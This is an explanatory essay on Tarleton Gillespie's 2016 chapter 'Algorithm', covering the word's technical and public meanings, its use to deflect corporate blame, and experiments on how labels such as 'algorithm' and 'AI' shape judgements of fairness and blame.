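# Tarleton Gillespie's essay "Algorithm" (2016) and the several meanings of the word

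## The essay and the engineer's meaning of "algorithm"

"Algorithm" is an essay by the media scholar Tarleton Gillespie, then at Cornell University and Microsoft Research. It appeared in 2016 as the second chapter (pages 18 to 30) of Benjamin Peters's *Digital Keywords*, a Princeton University Press collection on the vocabulary of computing. Gillespie writes about the word more than the technology. *Keyword* (2016), a post presenting the chapter on the academic blog Culture Digitally, lists four uses: a "trick of the trade" for programmers, a synecdoche (a part that names the whole) for entire information systems, a talisman with which companies claim authority and avoid blame, and shorthand for a broad turn towards procedure. Gillespie begins with the programmers' use, and the other three depart from it.

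The collection's model was *Keywords* (1976), in which the Welsh critic Raymond Williams traced how the meanings of words such as "culture" had changed over generations. Culture Digitally's *The Digital Keywords Workshop* (2013) set out a plan for contributors to post short drafts for open comment in the summer of 2014, meet in Tulsa that October to criticise them, and publish on the fortieth anniversary of Williams's book. Gillespie's abstract from that stage presents algorithms as the latest form of an old faith in procedure, after the census and the management of factory labour, but does not distinguish the word's meanings. He introduced the four uses in his draft of June 2014, where the abstract's theme became the last of them.

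Williams mostly studied how the meanings of words changed over time. In the 2014 draft of *Algorithm*, Gillespie is more concerned with competing uses of a word at the same time, especially between people inside and outside the technical professions. Williams had also noticed that people who complain that they don't speak the same language often mean that they value different things. According to the published abstract, *Keyword* (2016), algorithms are "often quite simple things" to software engineers and "something unattainably complex" to the public, while social scientists find it easier to announce the effects of algorithms than to define them. Gillespie does not ask everyone to adopt the engineers' meaning or any other single one. Ted Striphas's essay *Algorithmic Culture* (2015) stayed closer to Williams by tracing the history of "information", "crowd" and "algorithm" as words that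 had changed what "culture" means.

### What surrounds the algorithm

In the narrow sense used by engineers, an algorithm is a sequence of steps that turns an input into a desired output. Gillespie compares it to a recipe. Goffey (2008), in an earlier essay also titled "Algorithm", adds that an algorithm does not depend on any programming language or machine.

Before writing the recipe, engineers make what Gillespie calls a model, a statement of the problem and its goal in computable terms. (Today "model" usually means a trained neural network, which is something else.) A machine can't directly compute "give people the most relevant results," for example, so a search engine's designers substitute a goal that it can compute. They might attach weights to the items in an index, have the machine combine the weights that bear on a query, and call the design a success if more users click one of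 the first five results. Clicks then stand in for relevance, so a user who clicks on a misleading headline and regrets it counts as satisfied. The designers have also assumed that certain signals go together with clicks, and decided what figure is good enough.

Next is the algorithm, the steps that add up the values, deliver the results quickly, or find the strongest connections as the model defines "strong". Several algorithms can often do the same job. Gillespie's example is sorting a list alphabetically, which both bubble sort and Shell sort can do. Bubble sort goes through the list repeatedly and swaps neighbours that are in the wrong order. Shell sort first compares items some distance apart and then narrows the distance, so a badly misplaced item can travel further in one move. Engineers choose between them based on speed, memory use, and perhaps elegance.

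Gillespie concedes that alphabetical order is a somewhat misleading example because it has a right answer. A search engine has to aim for results that satisfy enough users, and a face detector has to aim to identify enough faces. Their designers need training data, which are examples with accepted answers, to derive the system's settings. Those answers come from designers who marked which photographs contain a face, or from past users who clicked one result and passed over another. The most common problem, according to Gillespie, is that the data a system processes in use differ from the data it was trained on. Sometimes this happens because something new has appeared in the world. Just as often, somebody thought a feature was irrelevant or removed it while cleaning up the examples.

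After that, engineers usually improve the system by adjusting the algorithm's weights and thresholds rather than designing a new algorithm. A search engine, for example, may count a word for more in one part of a page than in another, and may add points when two query words appear close together or when a page contains a word of the same category as the query term. Each of these figures reflects a small judgement about what matters. Finally, there is the application, the code that runs on servers, with helper programs around it, when a query comes in. Gillespie likens the algorithm to a story and the application to the book in the reader's hand. The application can carry values of its own, whichever algorithm it runs.

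A small example, invented here and not taken from Gillespie, separates these parts. Suppose a search engine ranks pages by this formula, where the click rate is the share of past users who clicked on a page when they saw it:

score = 3 × title matches + body matches + 5 × click rate

| Page | Title matches | Body matches | Click rate | Score with click weight 5 | Score with click weight 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
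| A | 1 | 2 | 0.2 | 6 | 5.4 |
| B | 0 | 4 | 0.6 | 7 | 5.2 |

Page B comes first when the click weight is 5, and page A comes first when it is 2. The order flips at 2.5, where both pages score 5.5. Whoever sets the weight decides which page most people will see first, without changing the procedure. Replacing bubble sort with Shell sort changes how long the machine takes but nothing a user could notice, because at each weight the two sorts produce the same order. The decision to count clicks at all belongs to the model, the click rates record what earlier users did, and the choice between 5 and 2 is tuning.

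This is why Gillespie places most of the values outside the algorithm in the narrow sense. A critic who kept strictly to the engineers' meaning would have to ask about the politics of bubble sort versus Shell sort, and would never ask why anyone wanted alphabetical order or why the designers trained on that set of examples. Gillespie allows that the narrow sense may yield insights too, and a note in the draft recommends a 2013 article by the anthropologist Paul Kockelman on sieves and spam filters.

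Another note links the scheme to the computer scientist Robert Kowalski's 1979 definition of an algorithm as "logic + control", with which Goffey also opens. The logic is the knowledge used to solve the problem, which determines what the algorithm means, and the control is the strategy for using that knowledge, which affects only efficiency. Gillespie's model corresponds roughly to Kowalski's logic, and Gillespie's algorithm to the control. Gillespie doesn't call the model "logic" because he reserves that word for the premise behind a whole algorithmic system. If the parallel holds and control affects only efficiency, two engineers who use the same model, data and weights cannot change who gets what by choosing different algorithms.

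### How far the claim holds

Some computer scientists also defend this distinction. Robin Hill, who teaches computer science at the University of Wyoming, named the two meanings in replies to comments on a May 2018 blog post. The i-algorithm (i for "imperative structure") is the engineer's object, deterministic and independent of context. The j-algorithm (j for "judge") is used to assess parole requests and loan applications, often badly. Hill describes the j-algorithm as the i-algorithm plus data or a decision tree. Hill tells students who propose to "make the algorithm more fair" that the i-algorithm is already as free of prejudice as a can opener, and attributes the trouble to what people add: the features they extract, the data they select, the ranking they program, and the way they label a result and act on it.

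Gillespie accepts that "algorithm" has several meanings, as long as people notice which one is being used. Hill thinks confusing them is harmful, because people may come to believe that more data or more rules will make a mechanism capable of judgment, and then rely on it when they should have consulted an expert. Hill would prefer not to use many of the harmful systems.

The two communities differ less sharply in their usage than either account suggests. In *Watching terms lose their meaning*, an undated post, a computer science teacher reserves "algorithm" for clear instructions that come to an end, such as the sorting method Quicksort, which can be proved correct. The teacher calls rules that a program derives from examples "heuristics", agrees that many are severely biased, and blames badly chosen examples. But the teacher also concedes that the narrow meaning has lost ground within the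 profession, citing a workshop on "Auditing Algorithms" that received public research funding. Gillespie also observes that designers slip into the broad meaning when they talk among themselves.

Hill's point about the can opener is too hasty, though, as a list of four scores shows. Two applicants, 5a and 5b, have equal scores, and the list 5a, 5b, 9, 1 must be sorted from high to low. Bubble sort swaps neighbours only if the one on the right is larger. It moves the 9 past 5b and then past 5a, and finishes with 9, 5a, 5b, 1. Shell sort with gaps 2 and 1 first compares items two places apart. It swaps 5a with the 9, which gives 9, 5b, 5a, 1. In the second round it compares neighbours, finds nothing out of order, and leaves the tied pair reversed. If there are two places to fill, bubble sort gives the second to 5a and Shell sort gives it to 5b, even though the model, the data and the weights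 are the same.

This counts less against Gillespie when scores are finely graded, because ties are then rare. A designer who notices the problem can also write a rule for ties, which moves the decision back into the model. If nobody notices it, the algorithm settles what the model left open. In Kowalski's terms, the logic "highest first" permits two correct answers here, so the control affects which answer is produced as well as how efficiently.

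Gillespie's concession about alphabetical order widens that opening. Most of the systems people worry about have no single right answer, only a target such as a share of satisfied users. Two procedures could each satisfy 90 users out of 100 but fail a different ten. Both would meet the target equally well, and an engineer who chose the faster one would also be choosing, without knowing it, which ten people the system fails.

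The philosopher Catherine Stinson (2025), in *Fuck the Algorithm*, a text dated January 2022, argues that algorithms themselves can be biased. Stinson starts from a 1990 engineering standard that defines an algorithm as a finite set of rules for solving a problem, and emphasises the problem, because the same rules may be harmless for one task and discriminatory for another. Stinson's example, too, is alphabetical order. In 2020 school boards in the Toronto area assigned children to online classrooms by surname and then fell behind in hiring teachers. Children whose surnames began with Z, most of them Chinese-Canadian, waited an extra two weeks for school to start. In US census data from 2000, Stinson found surnames in X, Y or Z among 6.8 per cent of people who identified as Asian or Pacific Islander and 0.75 per cent of those who identified as white. But at an exam Stinson once supervised,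 where all but one of about 80 students in the Z room were Asian, nobody was worse off, because the room had the same desks and lighting as the others.

Stinson uses the Toronto case to argue against a view that the AI researcher Yann LeCun, then at Facebook, expressed on Twitter in June 2020. After an image tool turned a blurred picture of Barack Obama into a white man, LeCun wrote, "ML [machine learning] systems are biased when data is biased." On that view, the remedy is better data. In Toronto the data, including the families' surnames, were already accurate, so there were no errors to correct.

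That is a good objection to LeCun but a weaker one to Gillespie. Bubble sort and Shell sort would have put the same children at the back of the queue, and "why alphabetical order?" is one of the questions Gillespie says the narrow meaning leaves out. Stinson and Gillespie agree on what went wrong but differ over whether the choice of a sorting rule is part of the algorithm, as Stinson holds, or comes before it. Stinson also distinguishes where a bias is located from who is to blame for it, which Gillespie's scheme could use. Finding the bias in a dataset does not show that the people who gathered the data were careless, and programmers with good intentions can still build a biased system. Stinson finds it hard to say whether the Toronto boards should have foreseen the delay.

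LeCun and Gillespie both direct attention away from the algorithm, but LeCun directs it only to the data, while Gillespie also includes the model, the weights and the application. The computer scientist Sara Hooker criticised the data-only view in 2021. *Bias in the Machine?* summarises her argument: repairing the data works only if the designers know in advance which sensitive attributes cause the harm and have complete, reliable labels for them. They rarely have both. Even then, a system may pick up a proxy, a feature that correlates with the missing one, as surnames did with ethnicity in Toronto. Hooker therefore wanted people to examine design decisions, the institutions around a system and the architecture of the trained network, as well as the data.

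Gillespie was already looking at most of that list, but not at architecture. The arrangement of a network's parts is neither a statement of the goal nor data, so it belongs nearer to the procedure. If it changes which people a system fails, Gillespie's division is hard to maintain for trained systems. Later work supports Hooker against the view that bias comes only from data, but does less to settle whether architecture has this effect. *Bias in the Machine?* cites Degelin and colleagues for the finding that fine-tuning and the way a network's layers respond to cues of social identity can both reproduce and intensify bias. Fine-tuning, which differs from tuning in Gillespie's sense, is further training of an already trained network, usually on new examples, so part of its effect may come from data. The finding about layers bears more directly on the procedure.

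*The Algorithmic Blind Spot* (2026) distinguishes data-driven bias from design-driven bias, under which it lists the choice of features, objectives and measures of success. All of these are parts of Gillespie's model. The current use of "design bias" is therefore consistent with Hooker's point that bias does not come only from data, and with Gillespie's view that the model is another place to look for it. To test the narrow claim on a trained system, researchers would have to hold the data, the goal and the measure of success fixed, change only the procedure, and compare who bears the errors.

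Bernhard Rieder, a media scholar at the University of Amsterdam who has written software for decades, gives a different reason for taking techniques seriously. Gillespie's draft cites Rieder's earlier work for the point that the values lie mostly in the problem and how designers model it. In *Engines of Order*, Rieder (2020) accepts that outsiders may never see all of Google's ranking or Facebook's filter. But developers build such systems from publicly available methods that anyone can study, including the workings and history of PageRank, the best-known part of Google's ranking.

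Rieder finds that these methods are more than a neutral means of carrying out somebody's values. People who wanted to remove the influence of librarians developed coordinate indexing, an early technique for searching document collections. It shifted power from the classification scheme to the query, so each search produced its own order instead of relying on a fixed map of knowledge. No choice of weights explains this large change in who organises information. Rieder also uses algorithms that analyse networks to argue that an algorithm's politics can depend on "small variations that lead to radically different outcomes".

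Rieder studies algorithmic techniques, which are broader than single procedures such as sorting. A technique combines a working method with the knowledge behind it, and developers adapt it to new uses. It includes some of what Gillespie would call the "model". This disrupts the sequence Gillespie describes, in which engineers formulate the problem and then look for steps to solve it. Rieder estimates that a developer can install a ready-made machine-learning library and train a first classifier in little more than an hour, often with only a broad idea of how it works. Such libraries expand what developers think is possible, but also standardise it. A developer who uses one may adopt its way of posing the problem before anyone has written down a goal.

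## The wider meanings: whole systems, company defence and commitment to procedure

### One name for the whole system

People who complain that "the algorithm" has buried their posts usually mean the whole system that decided where the posts went, rather than a sequence of steps. That system includes the goal, the training data, the weights, the software, the hardware and the staff who maintain it. Gillespie calls this use a synecdoche and, to show how many people it covers, borrows the anthropologist Nick Seaver's image of hundreds of hands reaching into the system to rearrange it.

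The loose usage helps outsiders. A reporter who finds that a job site shows well-paid jobs mainly to men can challenge the site's algorithm without knowing whether the problem is in the model, the data or a threshold. Few journalists or sociologists have the training or the access to find out. Gillespie also allows that a well-designed system works as a single tool, so people are not always wrong to talk about it as one.

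Calling a whole system "the algorithm" suggests that it is a single object. A large service usually runs many tools together, and sometimes different tools for different users, so two people who compare notes about "the algorithm" may not have used the same one. The name also makes it easy to forget that people are involved and that one of them could answer for the result. Gillespie thinks the double meaning also explains some awkward conversations, since engineers who have the narrow sense in mind are often surprised that sociologists take an interest in their algorithms. In his view, whether to use the broad sense depends on the research question, because it is convenient for some questions and a hindrance for others.

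Paul Dourish, a researcher at the University of California, Irvine, thinks that people who focus on the algorithm overlook much of the program around it. In *Algorithms and their others* (2016), he points out that most of a working program reads files, contacts servers, checks for errors and keeps logs, none of which a programmer would call the algorithm. The algorithm may also have no single location. The procedure that prevents congestion on the internet governs two computers at once, and they often run different code, written by different people and owned by different organisations. An auditor who asked to see "the algorithm" there would not know where to look.

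Hardware can also change an algorithm's effects while the algorithm stays the same. Dourish gives the example of states that have stopped testing nuclear weapons by explosion and now try out new warheads by simulation. A faster computer makes new simulations practical, and with them new warheads. Gillespie includes hardware among the parts of an algorithmic system but says little about it. A critic who examined only the model, the data and the weights would miss the effect of the faster computer.

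Seaver's objection is more basic, because a synecdoche needs a whole for the part to stand for. In the Social Science Space interview *Nick Seaver on Dissecting the Algorithmic Organism* (2018), he describes a dating site whose users guess how the matching works and behave accordingly. Their guesses may be wrong, but the engineers still have to allow for the odd behaviour, so the mistaken beliefs change the system. Engineers with different jobs also understand the system differently. Seaver concludes that nobody can point to one place and call it the real algorithm, the thing with the social consequences. That seems right about a service that changes every week. It is less helpful to a rejected job applicant, who needs somebody to set a boundary around the system, even an arbitrary one, before anyone can be asked to explain it.

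### Something separate to blame

Companies benefit from using the word in public, because a service described as an algorithm sounds mathematical, consistent and impartial. Gillespie compares this with the support that statistics lend to a scientific claim, except that with an algorithm the people involved are one step further removed. People do not always defer to this authority. An investor may still prefer an experienced broker's forecast to a computed one, but the broker claims a different kind of trust, based on personal judgement. Beer (2017), in *The Social Power of Algorithms*, likewise treats the idea of the algorithm, apart from any actual software, as a way to promote a belief in calculated objectivity.

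As a talisman, the word "algorithm" also protects the company that uses it. When a search engine returns something offensive, the company can say that the algorithm produced it, much as a manufacturer might blame the assembly line for a faulty car. In Gillespie's account, the word makes the algorithm seem separate from the company, so the algorithm gets the credit for efficiency and the blame for mistakes. This benefits the company, while the public loses sight of the people who built the algorithm and could change it.

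A firm can also attribute its results to its users. In *Q&A*, Caroline O'Donovan (2014) interviewed Gillespie for Nieman Lab a few weeks after the draft essay appeared. Gillespie said that a platform that bases its display on what people do can present itself as "a user-driven mega-community", and that this misrepresents the decisions behind the display. For example, Twitter compiled its list of trending topics from users' tweets, but it chose to give more weight to a hashtag that appeared among several unconnected groups than to heavy discussion within one close-knit group. It could have done the reverse and shown people an intense conversation they would otherwise never have heard of. Gillespie suggested that platforms let people change such settings and watch the ranking move, so that they could see how much it depends on those settings.

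In another case involving the same list, the company's claim of ignorance may have been true. Dourish retells an episode that Gillespie had written about in 2011, when Occupy Wall Street activists noticed that their protests never became a trending topic and some suspected censorship. Twitter's engineers denied it, but could not say why the topic had failed to trend. They knew which factors counted and how much, but the outcome also depended on how millions of tweets had spread at the time, which nobody could reproduce. So "the algorithm did it" is sometimes an honest way of saying that no one chose this particular result, though it doesn't explain who chose the rule. A rule that discounted close-knit groups might well have worked against a protest movement, whether or not anyone at Twitter had thought of that.

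Gillespie observes that critics who refer to "Facebook's algorithm" often mean Facebook itself, including its staff, priorities and business. This can be a good way to hold the company to account, because the possessive makes it harder for Facebook to treat the algorithm as an independent force that has little to do with the company's aims and business model.

But a critic who treats the company and its system as one may also get things wrong. A system does not always do what its owner wants, so a harmful ranking may show that Facebook failed to control its software and be only weak evidence of its intentions. Some decisions do not involve the ranking. Platforms remove obscene images sometimes by machine and sometimes by hand, so when a user blames the algorithm for a deleted photograph, a moderator may have deleted it. Several companies may also use the same technique, in which case a campaign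 against Facebook alone leaves the others still using it.

The published summary in *Keyword* mentions only one effect of the phrase, which is that blaming "Facebook's algorithm" "can implicitly shift responsibility away from the company that designed it". The draft argues that the phrase can work in both directions, which is more convincing because the effect probably depends on the sentence. "Facebook's algorithm hid the story" names an owner but blames the software, whereas "Facebook hid the story with its algorithm" holds the company responsible. Only experiments with readers can show how much such wording matters.

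Gillespie proposes no regulation, but the essay is useful to people who govern these systems because of its remarks on accountability. Officials who accept that the algorithm was responsible have nobody to question, while those who assume that everything the system did was company policy may spend months looking for an intention when the fault was neglect.

### Commitment to procedure

Scholars often use the word as an adjective, writing about algorithmic identity, algorithmic power or, in the case of Striphas, algorithmic culture, which arises as people hand cultural work over to computers and databases. According to *Keyword*, the real subject of such phrases is "the insertion of procedure into human knowledge and social experience". People first have to turn some part of social life into data that a machine can process, and then set up steps that will run repeatedly without them. Gillespie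 stresses that those who run the procedure no longer meet the people it affects, and feel less responsible for what happens to them.

A process can be algorithmic in this sense without a computer, so an assembly line could count. Gillespie's abstract refers to factory management, and in the draft he specifies Taylorism, named after Frederick Taylor, who timed workers' movements and prescribed the best way to do each job. He also adds actuarial tables and the growth of bureaucracy to his earlier example of the census. Scholars can therefore use the adjective "algorithmic" to connect a news feed with a century of argument about factories and offices, a connection the noun "algorithm" tends to discourage because it suggests a new invention.

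It also invites a false contrast. Gillespie asks what would count as *not* algorithmic and finds no easy answer, since a broker's forecast also comes from people, machines and rules. Admirers and opponents of algorithms both underestimate how much the human and algorithmic sides have in common, whether they are contrasting algorithmic impartiality with human bias or algorithmic coldness with human warmth. In the Nieman Lab interview, Gillespie gave some everyday precedents. Pop charts turned taste into numbers long before streaming, and a video shop that kept its pornography in a back room used its floor plan to control who saw it. Every such arrangement depends on somebody's idea of what it is for, and Gillespie wants people to examine those ideas.

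Gillespie does not think procedure is always bad. Where officials discriminate, make careless errors or give jobs to their relatives, people may want more of it, because a fixed rule leaves less room for favours. The draft compares an algorithmic system with heavy traffic seen from above. Drivers submit to rules they cannot argue with because they could not take part otherwise. The system treats them only as things that move and stop, its planners must try to foresee every encounter, and those in charge can cite "the system" whether it works or not. Drivers still find ways to do things nobody planned for. Yet Gillespie cannot see how else so many people could cross a city in a workable and fair way.

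The comparison is too favourable to recommender systems. Traffic rules are public, and a red light means the same thing to every driver. The weights in a news feed are usually secret, its results differ between people, and the company that sets the weights makes money from where the feed sends them. The case for procedure over discretion is strong when everybody can read the rule and check that officials applied it equally, but much weaker when whoever sets the weights has the discretion instead.

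"Procedure" may also no longer describe the technology. Offert and Dhaliwal (2025) argue in *The Method of Critical AI Studies, A Propaedeutic* that critics were probably misapplying "algorithm" by the early 2010s, when they used it for anything that seemed to run predictably by rule. The textbook definition requires a start and an end, and large online services no longer had either in any obvious sense. They were also becoming less predictable. Companies routinely test different versions of a page on different users, and a chatbot may answer the same question differently twice, so a critic who builds a theory on one exchange has a sample of one. Gillespie's adjective, "algorithmic", still fits if it describes how an institution makes decisions, by automated steps at a distance from anyone responsible, but it fits badly if it implies that somebody wrote an if-then rule for each result.

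### Whose word it is

These wider uses leave critics to choose between using the word as the public does and adopting the engineers' definition. *Keyword* treats neither usage as authoritative. By contrast, *Data, Culture and the Ambivalence of Algorithms* cites Gillespie for three broad uses of the word that "obscure its meaning", which seems to imply that the technical sense is the true one.

Dourish recommends using the word as engineers do, though he does not grant engineers any special authority. "Algorithm" is a term of their trade, and a researcher who studies a trade should take its vocabulary seriously. Critics who redefine the word are also unlikely to persuade the people whose work they want to change.

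Seaver would not defer to the engineers, telling Social Science Space that the textbook definition was made for purposes such as measuring efficiency and leaves out exactly what social scientists want to know. Engineers can use the word loosely among themselves, but an anthropologist who did so in front of them would appear ignorant. Seaver infers that enforcing the definition "is really more about maintaining social boundaries than talking precisely". The engineers' own descriptions are not especially strict either. People who built recommender systems compared their work to gardening, plumbing, architecture and policing when they talked to Seaver.

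Hill's account of the profession supports Seaver on one point. Hill writes in Communications of the ACM that computer scientists who hear an algorithm called political simply switch to the public's meaning and carry on talking. They understand the complaint despite the loose word, but the word may still keep them from acting on it, since an engineer can agree that the system is unjust and hold that the algorithm, narrowly defined, is not at fault. Seaver's advice is better for deciding what to study, while Dourish's is better for a critic who wants a particular team to change something. The surest way to follow Dourish's advice is to avoid the word "algorithm" and name the threshold or the training data.

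Critics also risk building up the thing they attack. *Governing Algorithms* (Barocas, Hood and Ziewitz, 2013) described algorithms as "somewhat of a modern myth" and collected claims that they guide the journeys of a billion people and write symphonies as moving as Beethoven's. In 2016 Malte Ziewitz called the usual story about algorithms the "algorithmic drama". In the first act, the algorithm is portrayed as powerful. In the second, it is portrayed as impossible to understand, which makes it seem even more powerful. People then call for regulation, but run into the supposed impossibility of understanding what they want to regulate.

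Gillespie mostly resists this plot. The earlier essay *The Relevance of Algorithms* (2014) directs readers to the "warm human and institutional choices" behind the technology, and the draft repeatedly discusses the people who make those choices. But the draft returns to the plot's first act at the end, where it places procedural order at the centre of the networks on which everyone increasingly depends.

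### From "algorithm" to "AI"

Much of this now applies to "AI". Suchman (2023), in *The uncontroversial ‘thingness’ of AI*, asks how people came to treat AI as a single thing while disagreeing about almost everything it does. Opponents who warn of what AI will do to work or democracy have already accepted that there is one "it" which acts, and Suchman thinks they help sustain that idea. Suchman sees the same loss that Gillespie saw in the synecdoche, but is more suspicious of the cause. In a passage quoted by Stephen Downes, Suchman attributes the effect to a "strategic vagueness that serves the interests of its promoters". Suchman describes AI more plainly, as a label for techniques that extract statistical correlations from large datasets.

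The public's use of "AI" is harder to correct than its use of "algorithm". An engineer can point to bubble sort and say that this is what "algorithm" means, but "AI" has no equally small and settled object behind it. The words also differ in the authority they carry. "Algorithm" suggests mathematics, while "AI" suggests a mind, an idea that Bender (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, traces partly to fiction, from Karel Čapek's robots of 1920 to Isaac Asimov's of the 1940s. A company can therefore seem less responsible when it blames AI than when it blames an algorithm, because a mind is much more like a culprit.

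In February 2026, *First Monday* published *De-anthropomorphizing "AI": From wishful mnemonics to accurate nomenclature*, in which Nanna Inie, Peter Zukerman and Emily Bender propose changing the vocabulary used for AI. The title refers to an old complaint about programmers who name software after the ability they hope it has. A month earlier, in *We Need to Talk About How We Talk About 'AI'*, Bender and Inie (2026) had argued that AI systems do not "make up" facts or make "mistakes", and had called them "probabilistic automation". They fear that human-sounding words hide the systems' limitations. A second reason to avoid such words, however capable the systems become, is that saying software made a mistake shifts responsibility away from whoever decided to rely on it.

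Gillespie's questions also apply to the replacement terms. "Probabilistic automation" removes the imaginary mind, but leaves out whoever runs or profits from the automation. Glessmer (2026), who writes about university teaching and had read the proposal, chose to say "AI products" instead of "AI tools" because companies sell them for profit. "AI products" describes the technology less exactly, but is more useful to someone who wants to know who is responsible for it.

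More technical-sounding words do not necessarily help. Language Log's *"Basically pleasant bureaucrat" vs. "Sexy murder poet"* (2026) reproduces the abstract of a conference paper by Travis LaCroix, Fintan Mallory and Sasha Luccioni about terms such as "hallucination", "alignment" and "agent". Each has a narrow definition among specialists and a broader, more human meaning for everyone else, and the paper argues that people use this double meaning strategically. Gillespie's evidence about "algorithm" suggests some caution about motives. Engineers shift between the word's meanings even among themselves, when they have no customers to impress, so a company can benefit from an ambiguity that nobody planned.

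Offert and Dhaliwal find that calling AI a "black box" also serves both critics and companies, since it gives critics something sinister to expose and companies something impressive to sell. Yet new AI systems, like the ranking systems Rieder discusses, rest largely on known methods and often contain whole earlier models. Offert and Dhaliwal prefer the term "pipelines", in which several datasets, models and databases feed into one another. This term shows the many tools that "the algorithm" and "AI" reduce to one. But the loose word "algorithm" had the great convenience of letting reporters ask who was responsible for a system's output before they knew much about the system. To ask the same question about a pipeline, they would first have to learn a good deal about it.

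## Experiments on how the word affects judgement

Gillespie offers no measurements, but the essay implies two claims that experiments can test. One is that people see a system differently when somebody calls it an algorithm. The other, which follows from the talisman argument, is that a company escapes some of the blame for a mistake if it can say an algorithm made it.

### One system under ten names

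Langer, Hunsicker and colleagues (2022) tested the first claim in *Look! It's a Computer Program! It's an Algorithm! It's AI!* by changing only a system's name. In their first study, 397 people, most of them from the UK, each saw one of ten terms, including "algorithm", "artificial intelligence", "computer program", "robot" and "sophisticated statistical model". Without being told what the system did, they rated six of its properties. The choice of term explained 44 per cent of the variance (the spread in people's answers) in familiarity and 36 per cent in tangibility (how clear a picture the term brought to mind). It explained 18 per cent for competence, 14 per cent each for controllability and human-likeness, and 11 per cent for complexity.

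The two largest figures are less surprising than they look, because participants had only the word to go on, and the ten terms don't all mean the same thing in ordinary English. For example, anyone can picture a robot, and most people have used a computer.

Participants found "algorithm" more familiar, harder to picture and less capable than "artificial intelligence". They did not rate it as significantly less complex, which fits Gillespie's remark that algorithms seem very complex to the public. These ratings predate ChatGPT, so "artificial intelligence" may since have become just as familiar.

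These ratings are only indirect evidence of what laypeople think an algorithm is. Langer and colleagues also asked participants to explain their term in their own words, but left the answers out of the paper and offered them on request. Someone who finds the word familiar could be thinking of a recipe-like procedure, a news feed or the company that runs it, and we can't tell which from a rating.

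The same participants judged whether the system would do better or worse than a human at 13 tasks, from predicting the weather to diagnosing mental illness. Here the name made no significant difference. On a five-point scale, ratings for "algorithm" and "artificial intelligence" differed by 0.04, while ratings for identifying faces and diagnosing mental illness differed by 1.7. Langer and colleagues suspect that the comparison with a human led people to treat every term as simply "not a human".

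For their second study, with 622 people, they put the names into stories from a well-known experiment that Min Kyung Lee published in 2018. Lee had used the word "algorithm" throughout. When a job seemed to need human skills, as hiring and evaluating staff did, her participants thought an algorithm was less fair than a human manager and trusted it less. She found no significant difference for more mechanical jobs, such as assigning work.

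Langer and colleagues reused two of Lee's stories. In one, a system evaluates a call-centre worker named Chris from the content and tone of his calls. In the other, it tells Chris which part of a factory's machinery to check. Each participant read one story, in which the decision came from "a manager" or from a system with one of six names. Ratings of fairness and trust were higher when the system was called an "algorithm" than when it was called "artificial intelligence". The choice between these terms made no difference to ratings of procedural justice, which was measured with seven questions about matters such as freedom from bias. Fairness and trust were each measured with a single question, and the researchers suggest that small effects of wording may cancel out over several. Another possibility is that the word affects people's first impression more than their view of the procedure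 once they think about its parts.

The paper describes "algorithm" as having an overall advantage, but the regression used staff evaluation as its baseline, so strictly the figures compare the words only in that story. Wording also mattered more there. Average fairness ranged from 3.00 to 4.05 on a seven-point scale, depending on the name, compared with 5.56 to 5.91 for assigning work. The system's task affected the ratings much more than its name did, since even the lowest-rated name in the factory scored a point and a half higher than the highest-rated name in the call centre.

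The attempt to repeat Lee's findings only partly succeeded. As Lee had found, people rated the system below the manager for evaluating staff, whatever it was called, and saw no significant difference in fairness for assigning work. But their trust depended on the word. They trusted a "computer program" or "robot" about as much as the manager, with no significant difference, but trusted an "artificial intelligence", "automated system", "sophisticated statistical model" or "algorithm", Lee's own term, significantly less. Researchers who had tested only "computer program" would therefore have reported that Lee's result on trust held up, even though it did not with the word she used.

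Wording cannot be the whole explanation, because the result changed even when the word stayed the same. The participants, the date or chance must have played a part. The factory story also had only 316 readers across seven versions, or about 45 each, so a small shift in the ratings could move a term from one group to the other. The results are therefore weak evidence that people trust robots more than algorithms, and they give good reason to distrust any conclusion that rests on a single label.

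People do not always judge a system more favourably when it is called an "algorithm". Langer and colleagues point out that Lee's participants preferred a human to an "algorithm" for hiring, while Marcinkowski and colleagues found a preference for "AI technology" over humans in university admissions. The two studies differed in more than the label, and this research does not reliably show which term is more flattering.

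### An algorithm's mistake and an employee's

In experiments on the second claim, some participants usually read that an algorithm made a mistake, while others read that an employee made it. This tests whether a company benefits from having an algorithm to blame, not whether it benefits from using the word "algorithm".

Srinivasan and Abi (2021), in *When Algorithms Fail*, found that the word "algorithm" often affects people's judgement. In one of their eight main studies, 157 people read that an electronics retailer had run a charity advertisement with "Chinese Virus" in its headline. They could then donate part of their 150-cent fee to the charity through the retailer. Those told that computer algorithms had designed the advertisement gave 21 cents on average, and those told that managers had designed it gave 8.

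Other studies measured attitudes to the organisation after an error. The table shows how easily the advantage disappeared (higher scores are more favourable).

| Error | Algorithm responsible | Employees responsible |
|---|---|---|
| Investment losses | 4.25 | 3.63 |
| Investment losses, algorithm named "Charles" | 3.74 | 3.63 |
| Offensive posts on Twitter | 4.76 | 4.20 |
| Offensive posts, "machine learning algorithms" | 4.21 | 4.20 |
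| University admissions, wrong test scores | 4.46 | 3.99 |
| University admissions, low personality ratings | 3.76 | 4.28 |

The Twitter study comes closest to testing the word's effect. Participants who read about "algorithms" were more forgiving than those who read about "machine learning algorithms", although the second group also read a sentence explaining that such algorithms learn from past data. Srinivasan and Abi propose that people forgive an algorithm because they think it is less able to intend and act than a person, and that they become less forgiving when it seems more human. If so, the word "algorithm" best protects a company from blame when it suggests a mindless mechanism, and a company that boasts about how much its system learns may lose some of that protection.

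In Srinivasan and Abi's study about a cruise-control defect in Fiat Chrysler cars, people held an algorithm less responsible for the defect than they held employees (4.53 against 5.11 on a seven-point scale). They also thought better of the brand when the algorithm was at fault. This does not quite match Gillespie's description of the algorithm as taking the blame for the company, because some of the blame seems to have disappeared without passing to anyone. However, Srinivasan and Abi asked only how responsible the source of the error was, not how responsible the firm was.

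In the charity study, participants who read about algorithms still thought a human at the retailer had helped cause the error, rating the human's part in causing it 5.81 out of 7. In another study, people thought better of Fiat Chrysler after an algorithm's error if it promised more technological supervision than if it promised more supervision by managers. Srinivasan and Abi advise marketers not to publicise human supervision in such cases. A company that followed this advice would hide the people whom Gillespie wants the public to notice.

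In *Algorithmic Discrimination Causes Less Moral Outrage than Human Discrimination* (2022), Bigman, Wilson and colleagues described to participants a technology firm that hired almost no women because either a personnel specialist or a self-learning algorithm had given them low ratings. On a scale from 0 to 100, outrage at the discrimination averaged 73 for the specialist and 61 for the algorithm. The first 240 participants had shown no significant difference, so the team registered a plan for a larger sample and recruited about 800 in all. Outrage was also lower for the algorithm in five further studies, including one with about 1,500 people chosen to resemble the British population, where the effect was small.

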